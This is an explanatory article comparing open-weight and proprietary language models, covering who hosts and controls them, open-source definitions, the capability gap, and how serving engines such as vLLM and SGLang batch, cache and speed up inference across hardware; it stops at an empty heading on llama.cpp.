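# Open-weight and proprietary language models: how they are served, what they cost and who controls them

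## What open-weight and proprietary models are, and who runs them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Some organisations keep the models they train on servers they control and sell the models' answers as a service. These models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude, are called proprietary, or closed. Other organisations publish the trained model as a file that anyone may download and run. These models, such as R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are called open-weight. The choice affects who pays for the hardware, who can read what users type, who can add or remove protections against harmful use, and who can switch the model off. By 2026, both governments and companies were arguing over this choice.

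### Weights, tokens and requests

A language model contains a network of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. In the first stage of training, developers show the network enormous amounts of text and adjust the weights slightly after each wrong prediction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, this stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

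Training a language model produces a long list of numbers, called weights. Qwen3-235B, which the Chinese company Alibaba published in July 2025, has 235 billion of them. At two bytes each, they make a file of about 470 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training is expensive but copying the weights costs almost nothing, and most of the dispute over open weights starts from there. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that the weights capture what the model has learned, and that whoever has them can reuse or adapt the model.

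To run a model, software loads the weights into the memory of one or more chips. It splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a row of numbers. The model's layers process these numbers and produce a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so in the basic procedure an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes through the model. Engineers call this inference, to distinguish it from training. The weights stay fixed during inference, so the model does not learn during a conversation, and anything it appears to remember has to be supplied again with the text.

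Most people never handle the weights. Their app or program sends a request over the internet to a host, the organisation whose chips run the model. The request goes through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for requests between programs. Each request names a model and includes the text so far, along with settings such as a limit on the length of the answer. The host runs the model, counts the tokens in the request and the reply, and sends the reply back. The host must ordinarily have the text in readable form to do this.

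The host can also put its own instructions ahead of the user's text, or run a filter that blocks certain questions or answers. Bengio and colleagues therefore distinguish between a model and a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. A person who downloads weights gets only the model and must build any other parts they want.

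### Four arrangements

Nearly all use of language models falls under one of four arrangements. In the table, a prompt is the text a user sends, and changing a model means altering its weights or replacing it with another version.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who sees the prompts | Who sets the rules | Who can change the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model on its developer's service | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
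| Closed model sold through a cloud partner | The developer, with a copy on the cloud company's servers | The cloud company; the developer too if the contract says so | The developer and the cloud company together | The developer, which supplies new versions to the cloud company |
| Open-weight model run by an outside host | Anyone who downloads them | The host | The host, within the licence | The host, for its own service |
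| Self-hosting | The user, like anyone else | The user | The user, within the licence | The user |

The developer's own service is the simplest case, because one organisation fills every role. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model that customers can fine-tune (train further on their own examples) through the API. However, OpenAI keeps the altered weights, and customers can use them only for as long as OpenAI offers the service.

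Developers sell proprietary models through cloud partners largely because many businesses already keep their data with a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and would rather buy a model there than send documents to a new supplier. Anthropic, for instance, sells Claude both directly and through Amazon's Bedrock service. The weights stay secret, but buying through a partner involves two companies, and the contract between them determines which can read prompts or refuse a customer. These terms can vary by partner.

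The developer of an open-weight model may have no part in running it. Together and Fireworks, for example, are American companies that run models published by others and charge for their use. The research group Epoch AI tested DeepSeek-V3.2 through both DeepSeek's own API and Fireworks. The published weights were the same, but the prompts went to a Chinese company in the first case and an American one in the second. Customers of DeepSeek's own API send the developer their prompts and follow its rules, as customers of a closed developer do, but they can use the same model through another host if they dislike the terms.

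Self-hosting ranges from running a small model on a laptop to running one on servers rented by a bank. Its advantage, as Bengio and colleagues note, is that users need not send sensitive data to anyone else's server. This is fully true only on hardware the user owns, since anyone who rents machines must still trust their owner. Users who host a model also have to maintain it themselves. The developer of a closed model can fix a fault for all users at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only release a better version and hope that people install it.

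The arrangements apply to individual models, so a single company may appear in several rows. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and began selling GPT-5 as a service two days later. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models but not those of Gemini. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3-235B but offered the larger Qwen3-Max only through an API.

### Open-weight is less than open-source

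Newspapers and companies often call any downloadable model "open source", though most are less open than the term implies. Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access. The first four count as closed: no access outside the developer (Google's Flamingo), use through a single application (the image generator Midjourney), use through an API (Claude 4), and fine-tuning through an API. At the fifth level, people can download the weights, as with DeepSeek R1 and Meta's Llama 4. At the sixth, the developer also publishes the data and code, but under a licence that limits their use, as with BLOOM, from the BigScience research collaboration. The seventh level removes those limits.

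Only the last of these comes close to what open source means for ordinary software. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition for software, has published a separate one for AI. It asks for four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To allow this, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code used to train and run the model, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

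Few well-known models meet this definition. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers who tried out the definition passed Pythia, Amber, CrystalCoder, Google's T5 and OLMo, from the non-profit institute Ai2. They failed Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral for missing components, unsuitable licences or both. BLOOM would probably have passed under a different licence. The initiative does not treat these results as certification. OpenAI's gpt-oss is open-weight rather than open source. Epoch AI classes its weights as unrestricted, but OpenAI withheld the training data and training code, so outsiders cannot retrace how the model was made.

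Some critics think the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI is too lax. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objects that it allows secret training data. He argues that the data is a neural network's source code because it programs the model. The Open Source Initiative replies that sharing some data, such as medical records, would be illegal, and that requiring all of it would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. It adds that its volunteers found the training code more important than the data for modifying a model.

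Schneier's word "secret" is too strong, because the definition requires a complete description of all the data, including where it came from and how the developer selected it, even if the data stays private. But the volunteers' finding concerns modification, while the definition also includes the freedom to study, and the initiative itself grants that training data matters for study. A researcher who wants to know whether a model worked out an answer or had seen it in training needs the text itself, not just a description. Ai2 makes this case for its own models, noting that researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins universities have worked with the training data and its provenance as well as the weights.

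The dispute makes little difference to the four arrangements. An outside host or a self-hosting company needs the weights, a licence and the code that runs the model, and it can fine-tune the model without the original training data. That may be one reason the stricter term is now used less. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) concludes that the definition did not gain support and that people now speak of open-weight models.

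### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

The release of weights first became a public controversy in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only a small version, saying that people might use the full model to produce deceptive text in bulk. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, a policy that became known as staged release. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, only as a service, and it published no further weights for a language model for five years.

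In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download, and Meta could not get them back. On 18 July 2023 Meta made the weights of Llama 2 available to most businesses as well, under a licence with some restrictions.

Until January 2025, the strongest open-weight models had come mainly from American and European developers. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model trained to reason through a problem in steps before answering. Bengio and colleagues judge its performance comparable to that of OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, on a number of benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). In August 2025 OpenAI returned to open weights with gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The OECD's *AI openness* reports that some people welcomed the release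 for its transparency, while others feared that it would speed up malicious use.

Meta had done more than any other American company to make open weights common, but on 8 April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists as available through an API, with no weights to download. Meta now sold a leading model the way OpenAI and Anthropic did. By then the strongest open-weight models came from China, among them Alibaba's Qwen, Z.ai's GLM and Moonshot AI's Kimi. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026.

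Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, treat that summer as the real break. They write that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks and longer autonomous tasks that built Anthropic's revenue. The claim about R1 is surely too sweeping, but the comparison is still informative about 2026 because it rests on the work customers pay for, and a model can do well on a benchmark without being much use for that work.

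### How far behind open-weight models are

The most careful general estimate, from Epoch AI, is that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch AI compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and counted the days since the best closed model's score was last at a level the open model could plausibly match. It then averaged these daily gaps.

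The size of the gap depends on what "plausibly match" means. Because the scores carry some error, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. This test is generous, especially when the scores are less certain, because a wider margin of error makes the weaker model more likely to come out ahead. If the open model must have the higher best estimate, the average gap grows to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, appeared on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. On the stricter test, K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind on the day it came out. Yet Epoch AI's intervals for the two scores, 148 to 159 and 151 to 161, mostly overlap.

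In the same study, the gap averaged 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier found a gap of three months and about 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025. Open-weight developers have therefore kept pace with the frontier but have not narrowed the gap.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the gap between open-weight and closed models may be longer than four months. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones. Closed laboratories also do not always release their best models, so outsiders may be unable to test the most capable ones.

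The study ended before Kimi K3 appeared. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a later comparison, using 17 June data from a different index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older, but it was well behind the best closed model on the index, Claude Fable 5, which scored 60.

The only measurements since K3 are of single skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its studies, puts open-weight models about seven months behind in September at working out furniture assembly from photographs, and six to seven months behind in October on cyber tasks. Both lags are longer than four months, as expected if the general index understates how far open models trail, but two narrow skills are weak evidence of a general gap.

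## How a serving engine answers many users at once

How well a host can serve a model depends partly on its serving engine, the software that loads the weights onto the chips, schedules requests and sends back the answers. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used engines that anyone can download, began in university research groups. Both use a few methods that let one server answer hundreds of people at once.

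### Reading the prompt, then writing the answer

Suppose a user sends a 2,000-token document and asks for a 200-token summary. In the first stage, called prefill, the engine runs all 2,000 tokens through the model together and produces the first token of the summary. In the second stage, called decode, it generates the other 199 tokens one at a time, with one pass through the model for each. The length of prefill determines how long the user waits for the answer to begin, and the speed of decode determines how fast the rest appears.

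The two stages are limited by different parts of the chip. Most hosts use graphics processors (GPUs), which keep the weights in their main memory and copy them to their calculating units on every pass. During prefill, the GPU copies the weights once to process 2,000 tokens, so the calculating units stay busy and their speed limits how fast the stage runs. During decode, it copies just as many weights to calculate a single token, so the calculating units mostly wait for memory. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *DistServe* that one 512-token prompt was enough to almost fully occupy an Nvidia A100 running a model with 13 billion weights.

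Memory speed therefore limits decode speed. The *InferenceX Articles* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI chips, calculate the limit for Z.ai's GLM-5, which uses only part of its weights for each token. In a compact 4-bit format, GLM-5 needs about 21 gigabytes of weights per token. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips can read 64 terabytes per second from memory, so a lone user could receive at most 3,047 tokens per second. Real systems are much slower, because the GPU also loses time starting and synchronising many small pieces of work. Even at the limit, the calculating units would have spare capacity that other users' requests can fill.

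### The key-value cache

Serving other users also takes memory, because the engine has to store data for each conversation. In every layer, the model turns each token into two rows of numbers, a key and a value. To write the next token, it forms a third row, the query, compares it with the keys of all the earlier tokens, and adds up those tokens' values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the engine stores them in a key-value cache instead of recalculating them on every pass.

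The model does this comparison several times in parallel, in units known as heads. The size of the cache for one token is therefore:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. A model with 60 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 245,760 bytes, or about a quarter of a megabyte, for every token in every open conversation. Older designs needed more. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, calculate about 800 kilobytes per token for OPT-13B, which has only 40 layers but 40 key-value heads. Many newer models save memory by letting several query heads share one key-value head.

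Suppose a host has 48 gigabytes of memory left after loading the weights. The length of each answer isn't known in advance, so an engine may reserve room for the longest conversation it allows, say 8,192 tokens. That takes about 2 gigabytes per request, so 23 requests fit. If the typical conversation uses only 1,000 tokens, an engine that stored just those would need about 246 megabytes per request and could fit more than 190, about eight times as many on the same chip with the same model.

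### Keeping the batch full

Engines process requests in batches. Each pass reads the weights from memory once and calculates the next token for every request in the batch, so the requests share the time spent moving the weights. Early systems collected a fixed batch and ran it until every answer was complete. If four requests need answers of 50, 100, 200 and 800 tokens, the batch runs for 800 passes and has room for 3,200 tokens but produces only 1,150. About 64% of the capacity is unused, and the three users whose answers finish early have to wait for the fourth.

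Orca, a research system from 2022, removed this waste by rebuilding the batch after every pass. A finished request leaves immediately, and a waiting one takes its place. Engineers call this continuous batching, and vLLM and SGLang both use it. *GAUSS* (2026), which presents a simulator of serving systems, describes much of the later research as ways to keep that batch full.

Kwon and colleagues, who built vLLM, compared it with FasterTransformer, an Nvidia library without continuous batching. They gave FasterTransformer a simple scheduler that used fixed batches. vLLM sustained up to 22 times as many requests per second, but this overstates the benefit of continuous batching alone because vLLM also manages the key-value cache better.

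vLLM was built to handle the cache better. Existing systems reserved one unbroken stretch of memory in advance for each request's cache. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20.4% to 38.2% of this reserved memory held anything useful. Their method, PagedAttention, borrows from the way operating systems manage memory. It cuts the cache into small blocks, of 16 tokens by default, and puts each block wherever there is space. A table records where each conversation's blocks are. The engine adds a block only when the last one is full, so a 1,000-token conversation takes 63 blocks and wastes eight places instead of more than 7,000.

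At the same level of delay, vLLM handled two to four times as much work as FasterTransformer and Orca. Orca's code was not public, so Kwon and colleagues wrote their own versions of it. One version was given the length of each answer in advance, which is impossible in practice. Even against that version, vLLM sustained 1.7 to 2.7 times the request rate on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. The advantage shrank when the server had plenty of spare memory and the texts were short, because computation, not memory, then limited the speed. Looking up scattered blocks also made the attention step 20% to 26% slower, so the method is worthwhile only when memory is scarce.

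An engine that doesn't reserve a fixed amount of cache space for each request can run out of it. vLLM then interrupts the newest requests first. It either copies their cache to the server's ordinary memory or discards it and recalculates it later. Recalculating is fairly quick because the engine can process the prompt and the partial answer together in one prefill.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the combined effect of these methods. Processing 32 requests at a time with Hugging Face's general-purpose library gave 27.1 times the output of processing them one by one, and switching to vLLM multiplied output by another 20.5. Because the experiment compared whole systems, it could not separate the effect of paging from that of scheduling or faster low-level code. The results do show that a simple home-made setup is a poor guide to what the same hardware can do.

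Memory remains a limit in 2026. When the vLLM project (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on Nvidia's GB200 chips, it stopped at 5,120 simultaneous requests because the decoding chips were running out of room for the cache. SemiAnalysis ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB200 and on GB300, which has 50% more memory per chip. The larger memory allowed an arrangement that did not fit on GB200, and output rose by up to 2.83 times.

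### Reusing what requests have in common

Many requests begin with the same text. A company's chatbot puts the same instructions ahead of every question, and each new message in a conversation is sent with the whole conversation so far. The keys and values of a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that share their first 6,000 tokens also share that part of the cache. If the engine keeps that part after the first request, the second can skip most of its prefill.

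*SGLang* (2023) made this reuse automatic. Earlier engines usually discarded a request's cache after answering it. SGLang keeps it in a tree, where prompts with the same beginning share a trunk and split into branches where they diverge. When memory runs short, it deletes the least recently used branch ends. It can also process first the waiting requests that match the most stored text, though an unusual request may then wait indefinitely. On tasks that call a model many times with overlapping prompts, SGLang reached up to 6.4 times the throughput of the systems it was tested against, including vLLM, which has since added its own prefix reuse.

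Prompts in ordinary traffic also share much of their text. In *Mooncake*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the system that runs Moonshot's Kimi and publish a record of 23,608 requests from one hour of its traffic. The average prompt had 8,590 tokens and the average answer only 182. Up to 55% of the prompt text could come from the cache, although the sample favoured requests from the same session, which share more text. DeepSeek reported a similar share for its whole service. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025), its users sent 608 billion input tokens over 24 hours at the end of February 2025, and 342 billion of them (56.3%) were already in a cache on disk.

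Coding agents, which call a model again after every step, raise the share much further. SemiAnalysis tests serving systems by replaying real sessions from Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. The median request has 140,000 tokens, and an ideal cache could supply 99.2% of them. A typical request therefore contains about 1,100 new tokens, and an engine that recalculated everything would do more than a hundred times the necessary prefill.

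Some new models make this reuse harder. Kimi K3 replaces much of ordinary attention with a method that compresses earlier text into a state of fixed size, which saves memory in long conversations. But the engine can't recover an earlier state from a later one, so it can reuse a shared beginning only if it saved the state at the exact point where the prompts diverge. vLLM therefore stores a copy every 32,000 tokens and another at the end of each prompt, so the cache still grows with the text, but more slowly.

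### Guessing ahead

Speculative decoding also uses the computing capacity left idle during decode. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022), a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens. The large model would have to generate these tokens one at a time, but it can check them all in parallel in a single pass. The engine keeps the drafted tokens that come before the first one that fails.

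The test compares the probability q that the small model gave a token with the probability p that the large model gives it. The engine keeps the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the small model had given too low a probability. The result has the same probabilities as if the large model had written everything itself. If each drafted token has an 80% chance of being kept and the small model drafts three at a time, each pass of the large model yields almost three tokens on average, including the one that the large model always adds. Leviathan and colleagues measured a speed-up of two to three times on Google's T5-XXL.

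Early tests usually served one user at a time, when the chip has the most calculating capacity to spare. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, repeated the tests in vLLM with realistic batches. On school mathematics problems, a drafting method called EAGLE made an 8-billion-weight Llama model 1.73 times faster when it served one request and 1.21 times faster when it served 128. The drafter's size relative to the main model also matters. One pass of the drafter took about 12.5% as long as a pass of the 70-billion-weight model it assisted, but an estimated 37.5% as long as a pass of the 8-billion-weight model. With the smaller model, drafting three tokens therefore took longer than the pass it was meant to save.

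*AgentSpec* (2026) found that, with coding agents, speculative decoding was more than 2.5 times faster than ordinary decoding for a single request but slower above a batch size of 32. Liu and colleagues mostly found a gain at every batch size they tried, so the break-even point must depend on the model and the task. Both studies give the same cause. In a full batch the calculating units are already busy, and every rejected token takes time from another user's answer.

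Some developers now train the drafting layers together with the main model, which raises the share of drafted tokens it accepts. Hosts still use drafting at scale. Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations*, a public list of setups from its hardware tests since June 2026, includes one for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips that drafts six tokens at a time.

### Separate machines for reading and writing

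Continuous batching mixes new prompts with answers in progress, and the two can slow each other down. A long prompt can delay the next token for every other user in the batch. Zhong and colleagues measured this effect with a 13-billion-weight model on A100 chips, using 512-token prompts and 64-token answers. They looked for the highest request rate at which 90% of users got their answers within set time limits. A chip that did both jobs handled about 1.6 requests per second, while a chip that did only prefill handled 5.6 and one that did only decode handled 10. Two prefill chips and one decode chip could therefore handle 10 requests per second together, or 3.3 per chip, about twice the rate of a chip that did both jobs.

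The prefill machine must send the key-value cache to the decode machine, but Zhong and colleagues found that this added little delay over fast connections. Their system, DistServe, handled up to 7.4 times as many requests as existing engines within the same time limits. That is the best case, and the simple example above is closer to what an ordinary host might expect.

Moonshot built Kimi's service on the same split and organised it around the cache. A scheduler looks for a prefill machine that already holds, or can quickly fetch, the cache for the beginning of the new prompt. That machine calculates the rest and sends the cache layer by layer, as it works, to a decode machine, which then adds the request to its running batch. Spare memory and disks across the machines form one shared cache. Qin and colleagues report that the design let Kimi handle 75% more requests under real workloads.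 To protect company secrets, they ran their published experiments with a stand-in model built like Llama 2 70B, so outsiders cannot check how Moonshot's own model performed.

A cheaper alternative is to cut a long prompt into chunks and process one chunk in each decode pass, so that nobody's answer stops for long. Zhong and colleagues object that the engine must reload the cache of all earlier chunks for each new one, extra work that grows roughly with the square of the number of chunks. Mitra, Borkar and colleagues at Nvidia compared the arrangements for DeepSeek-R1. Separate machines did better when prompts were much longer than answers, but shared machines that processed prompts in chunks were competitive when answers were longer. Coding agents have huge prompts, which favours separate machines, although a good cache removes much of the prefill those machines would do.

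Both public engines now support the split, and their throughput has risen quickly. In May 2025 the SGLang team ran DeepSeek's model on 96 of Nvidia's H100 chips. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second for each eight-chip server. By September, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reported 26,156 input tokens per second for a single prefill chip and 13,386 output tokens per second for a single decode chip, 3.8 and 4.8 times the H100 figures. The later test used the newer GB200 and more compact number formats.

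In August 2026 the vLLM project announced more than 25,000 tokens per second per chip for Qwen3.5. That figure counts both input and output, and the test used about eight input tokens for each output token, so each chip generated only about 2,800 output tokens per second. The prompts were random text, so the engine could not speed up the test by reusing shared prefixes. Real traffic could benefit from prefix reuse, though real requests also arrive less evenly than those in a test.

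### Total output against each user's speed

With any of these methods, the host still has to choose how many requests to put in a batch. Suppose, for illustration, that each pass takes 10 milliseconds to move the weights, plus 0.1 milliseconds of calculation per request. Real systems follow the same pattern.

| Requests in the batch | Time per pass | Speed for each user | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
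| 1 | 10.1 ms | 99 tokens/s | 99 tokens/s |
| 100 | 20 ms | 50 tokens/s | 5,000 tokens/s |
| 400 | 50 ms | 20 tokens/s | 8,000 tokens/s |

Serving 100 requests at once instead of one halves each user's speed but multiplies total output by 50. Going from 100 to 400 cuts each user's speed by more than half and adds only 60% to total output, because calculation has become the bottleneck. In one of SemiAnalysis's measurements, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut a chip's total output from about 5,900 to 200.

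The same trade-off appears on a single cheap chip. *Sustained 70B-Class AWQ Inference on a Single NVIDIA L20* (2026) ran a model of about 70 billion weights for 24 hours with ten requests at a time. The chip generated 108.84 tokens per second in total, while each user received about 11 to 15. DeepSeek's users received only 20 to 22 tokens per second in early 2025, although its service ran on thousands of chips.

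Some providers now let customers choose a point on this curve. Anthropic offers Claude in a "Fast Mode" that runs at about 2.5 times the usual speed for roughly 6 to 12 times the price. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) attributes the extra speed to smaller batches, not secret hardware. This is an outside inference, but it is plausible because small batches alone can produce a similar speed-up at a similar increase in cost.

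TileRT, a newer engine, favors speed for each user over the number of users served at once. It turns the whole decode stage into one program that stays on the chips, which removes the delays between steps. SemiAnalysis blames those delays for the gap between real speeds and the memory ceiling. On eight B200 chips, TileRT gave a single user 340 tokens per second, against 181.4 for the fastest earlier result in the same benchmark. When SemiAnalysis tested it, each decode server could handle only one request at a time.

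A busy host may have no acceptable trade-off left between speed and the number of users it serves. Moonshot faced so much demand for Kimi that it had to reject some requests. Rejecting a request after prefill wastes the work already done on it, so Moonshot's scheduler tries to predict whether a decode machine will be free when prefill ends. If not, it rejects the request before prefill starts. Rejecting requests based only on current load made matters worse, because it caused the load to swing up and down.

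### Published engines and private ones

Because vLLM and SGLang are free and include nearly all of these methods, a host that has never trained a model can in principle run an open-weight one almost as efficiently as its developer. DeepSeek provides the best public test of this because it disclosed figures for its own service. According to DeepSeek's *open infra index*, each of its servers, with eight of Nvidia's H800 chips, processed 73,700 input tokens or wrote 14,800 output tokens per second. SGLang's figures from May 2025 were lower for input and higher for output. The comparison is inexact because DeepSeek's input figure benefits from its cache, its output figure comes from real traffic rather than a steady test, and the chips differ slightly. Even so, SGLang was clearly in the same range within about ten weeks of DeepSeek's disclosure.

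Outsiders can also repeat much of this work. The vLLM project publishes the settings behind its Qwen3.5 result, and Artificial Analysis lists 108 tested configurations with the commands that launch them. Improvements spread between the projects. SemiAnalysis counts more than 70 contributions to vLLM, SGLang, Mooncake and other tools by engineers who used its coding-agent benchmark as a guide. The vLLM project reports that software work alone raised its engine's output on DeepSeek's models from about 1,500 to 2,200 tokens per second on each H200 chip, a gain any host could get by updating.

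Published engines lag when a new model changes the design. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300* reports that V3.2, which uses a different form of attention, still had "significant room for improvement" compared with R1. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, report a hundredfold improvement in the 26 days after the release of DeepSeek V4. Anyone who hosted the model in its first week missed most of that improvement. The model's developer has known the design for months and can have its own engine ready on the day of release.

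The large closed developers have this advantage with every model, and their defenders say they also have optimisations they keep private. This is hard to test because these developers do not usually publish output per chip. The clearest evidence of private work comes from companies that release weights. Moonshot hid its real model in the Mooncake experiments, and the version of TileRT behind Xiaomi's fastest service, which the two teams designed together, was still unpublished in August 2026. If companies that release their weights keep serving software private, closed developers very probably do too, though how much they gain from it is unknown.

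The argument from special chips is better supported but narrower. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has been evaluating chips from Cerebras and Groq, which are built for speed at small batch sizes, and that Cerebras can run some models faster than any eight-GPU server. Other hosts can buy these chips too, and Google rents out the chips it designs. Special hardware therefore gives a company a lasting advantage only if it keeps the chips, or the software that makes them fast, for its own models.

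Large hosts have steadier demand than small ones, an advantage that downloading a model for free doesn't provide. Every method in this section works best with a full batch, and a small host cannot keep one full. If requests arrive independently and 10 are in progress on average, the number typically varies by about a third. With 10,000 in progress, it varies by about 1%, so the host can run close to capacity without making people wait. Scale also limits which methods a host can use. SGLang's 2025 result took 96 chips, and a company with two servers has few chips to split the work across.

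Even a large service is busier by day than at night. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), a copy of DeepSeek's account, says that the service used 278 servers at its peak and an average of 226.75 over 24 hours, about 82% of the peak. At night, DeepSeek moved the spare machines to research and training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also train models and could do the same, though none has published comparable figures. A host that only serves other people's models has no training runs to move onto its spare machines, so it must find night-time customers or pay for idle chips.

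## Running one model on many kinds of hardware

The figures in the previous section come almost entirely from Nvidia chips, but a weights file holds only numbers, and any chip with enough memory and speed could use it. The software between the weights and the chip ties a model to one kind of hardware, and developers wrote most of that software for Nvidia first.

### From the weights file to the chip

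That software has four main layers. The top layer is the model definition, code that describes how the weights fit together, including how many layers the model has, how many attention heads each has, and which tables of numbers to multiply in which order. Most developers write it with PyTorch, an open-source library for neural networks. The second layer is the serving engine, such as vLLM. The third is a compiler, which translates the definition's general instructions into a program for a particular chip, often merging several steps into one. The bottom layer consists of kernels, short routines that do the heavy arithmetic. Engineers tune each kernel to one chip design because the kernel's speed depends on details such as how much data fits beside the chip's calculating units.

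Many large models divide their weights into groups, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Google's code for running such models on its own chips, called TPUs, used to send two short lists between chips in separate steps, one showing which experts each token needed and the other how much each expert should count. Google merged the steps. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, put the saving at about 80 microseconds per layer for DeepSeek-V3, or 4.64 milliseconds over the 58 layers that use experts. A user who receives 50 tokens per second gets one every 20 milliseconds, so a saving of this size can be noticeable.

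Nvidia has the largest stock of software for running models on its chips. It introduced CUDA, its system for programming its GPUs, in 2007, and has since added compilers, debugging tools and libraries of ready-made kernels. Researchers built PyTorch, and later the serving engines, mainly on Nvidia machines. New models therefore tend to work there first, which gives other developers a reason to buy the same chips. Analysts call this advantage the CUDA moat. Rivals have equivalents, such as AMD's ROCm and Huawei's CANN, but Ibarra and colleagues write that the vLLM and SGLang projects still concentrate on Nvidia when adding support for a new model on its release day, and that coverage for AMD is "passable".

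### Datacentre engines and their plugins

Engines can reduce a host's dependence on CUDA by keeping the software above the chip-specific code the same. vLLM once kept the code for every kind of chip in its main program, which made new chips cumbersome to add. It now lets chipmakers put that code in a separate package called a plugin, which the engine finds at startup through a standard feature of Python. vLLM's *Plugin System* describes how the plugin for Intel's Gaudi chips registers itself this way without changing the engine's core code. vLLM's *Installation* also lists plugins for Huawei's Ascend, IBM's Spyre, and chips from MetaX in China and Rebellions in South Korea. Amazon has built a similar connection for its Trainium chips. Biran (2026), in *Pluggable PyTorch LLM Inference Architecture with vLLM and AWS Neuron Backends*, presents it as a way to add hardware without splitting the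 engine into separate versions.

The chip company Tenstorrent gave this design a harder test in September 2026, because its chips work quite differently from GPUs. They need their own scheduler, spread requests across chips differently, and choose some of the next tokens on the chip itself. vLLM's *Serving LLMs on Tenstorrent Hardware* (2026), written by Tenstorrent's engineers, reports that all of this fitted into a plugin. A customer's program sends the same requests as before, whichever chip runs the model.

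With plugins, the people who want a chip supported do the low-level work, and Google's experience suggests there is a lot of it. vLLM's first TPU version collected PyTorch operations and passed them to XLA, Google's compiler. Its second used JAX, a Google numerical library, with a translation layer for models that existed only in PyTorch. Google is now building a third, TorchTPU, which lets PyTorch treat a TPU as an ordinary device. SGLang's developers wrote a separate JAX engine for TPUs, though they are also adopting TorchTPU. In early September 2026 TorchTPU was still in private testing, and Google planned to publish it in mid-October.

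Even TorchTPU needs kernels written for TPUs. Work on its first model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, took hundreds of engineering hours, according to Ibarra and colleagues. Much of that work should carry over to other models, but not all of it, because each model divides differently among the chips. In Qwen3.5, for example, 32 query heads share two key-value heads. Eight devices can split the query heads evenly but not the key-value heads, so Google's engineers had to copy the key-value data to several devices or give each device its own set of requests.

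### llama.cpp and personal computers

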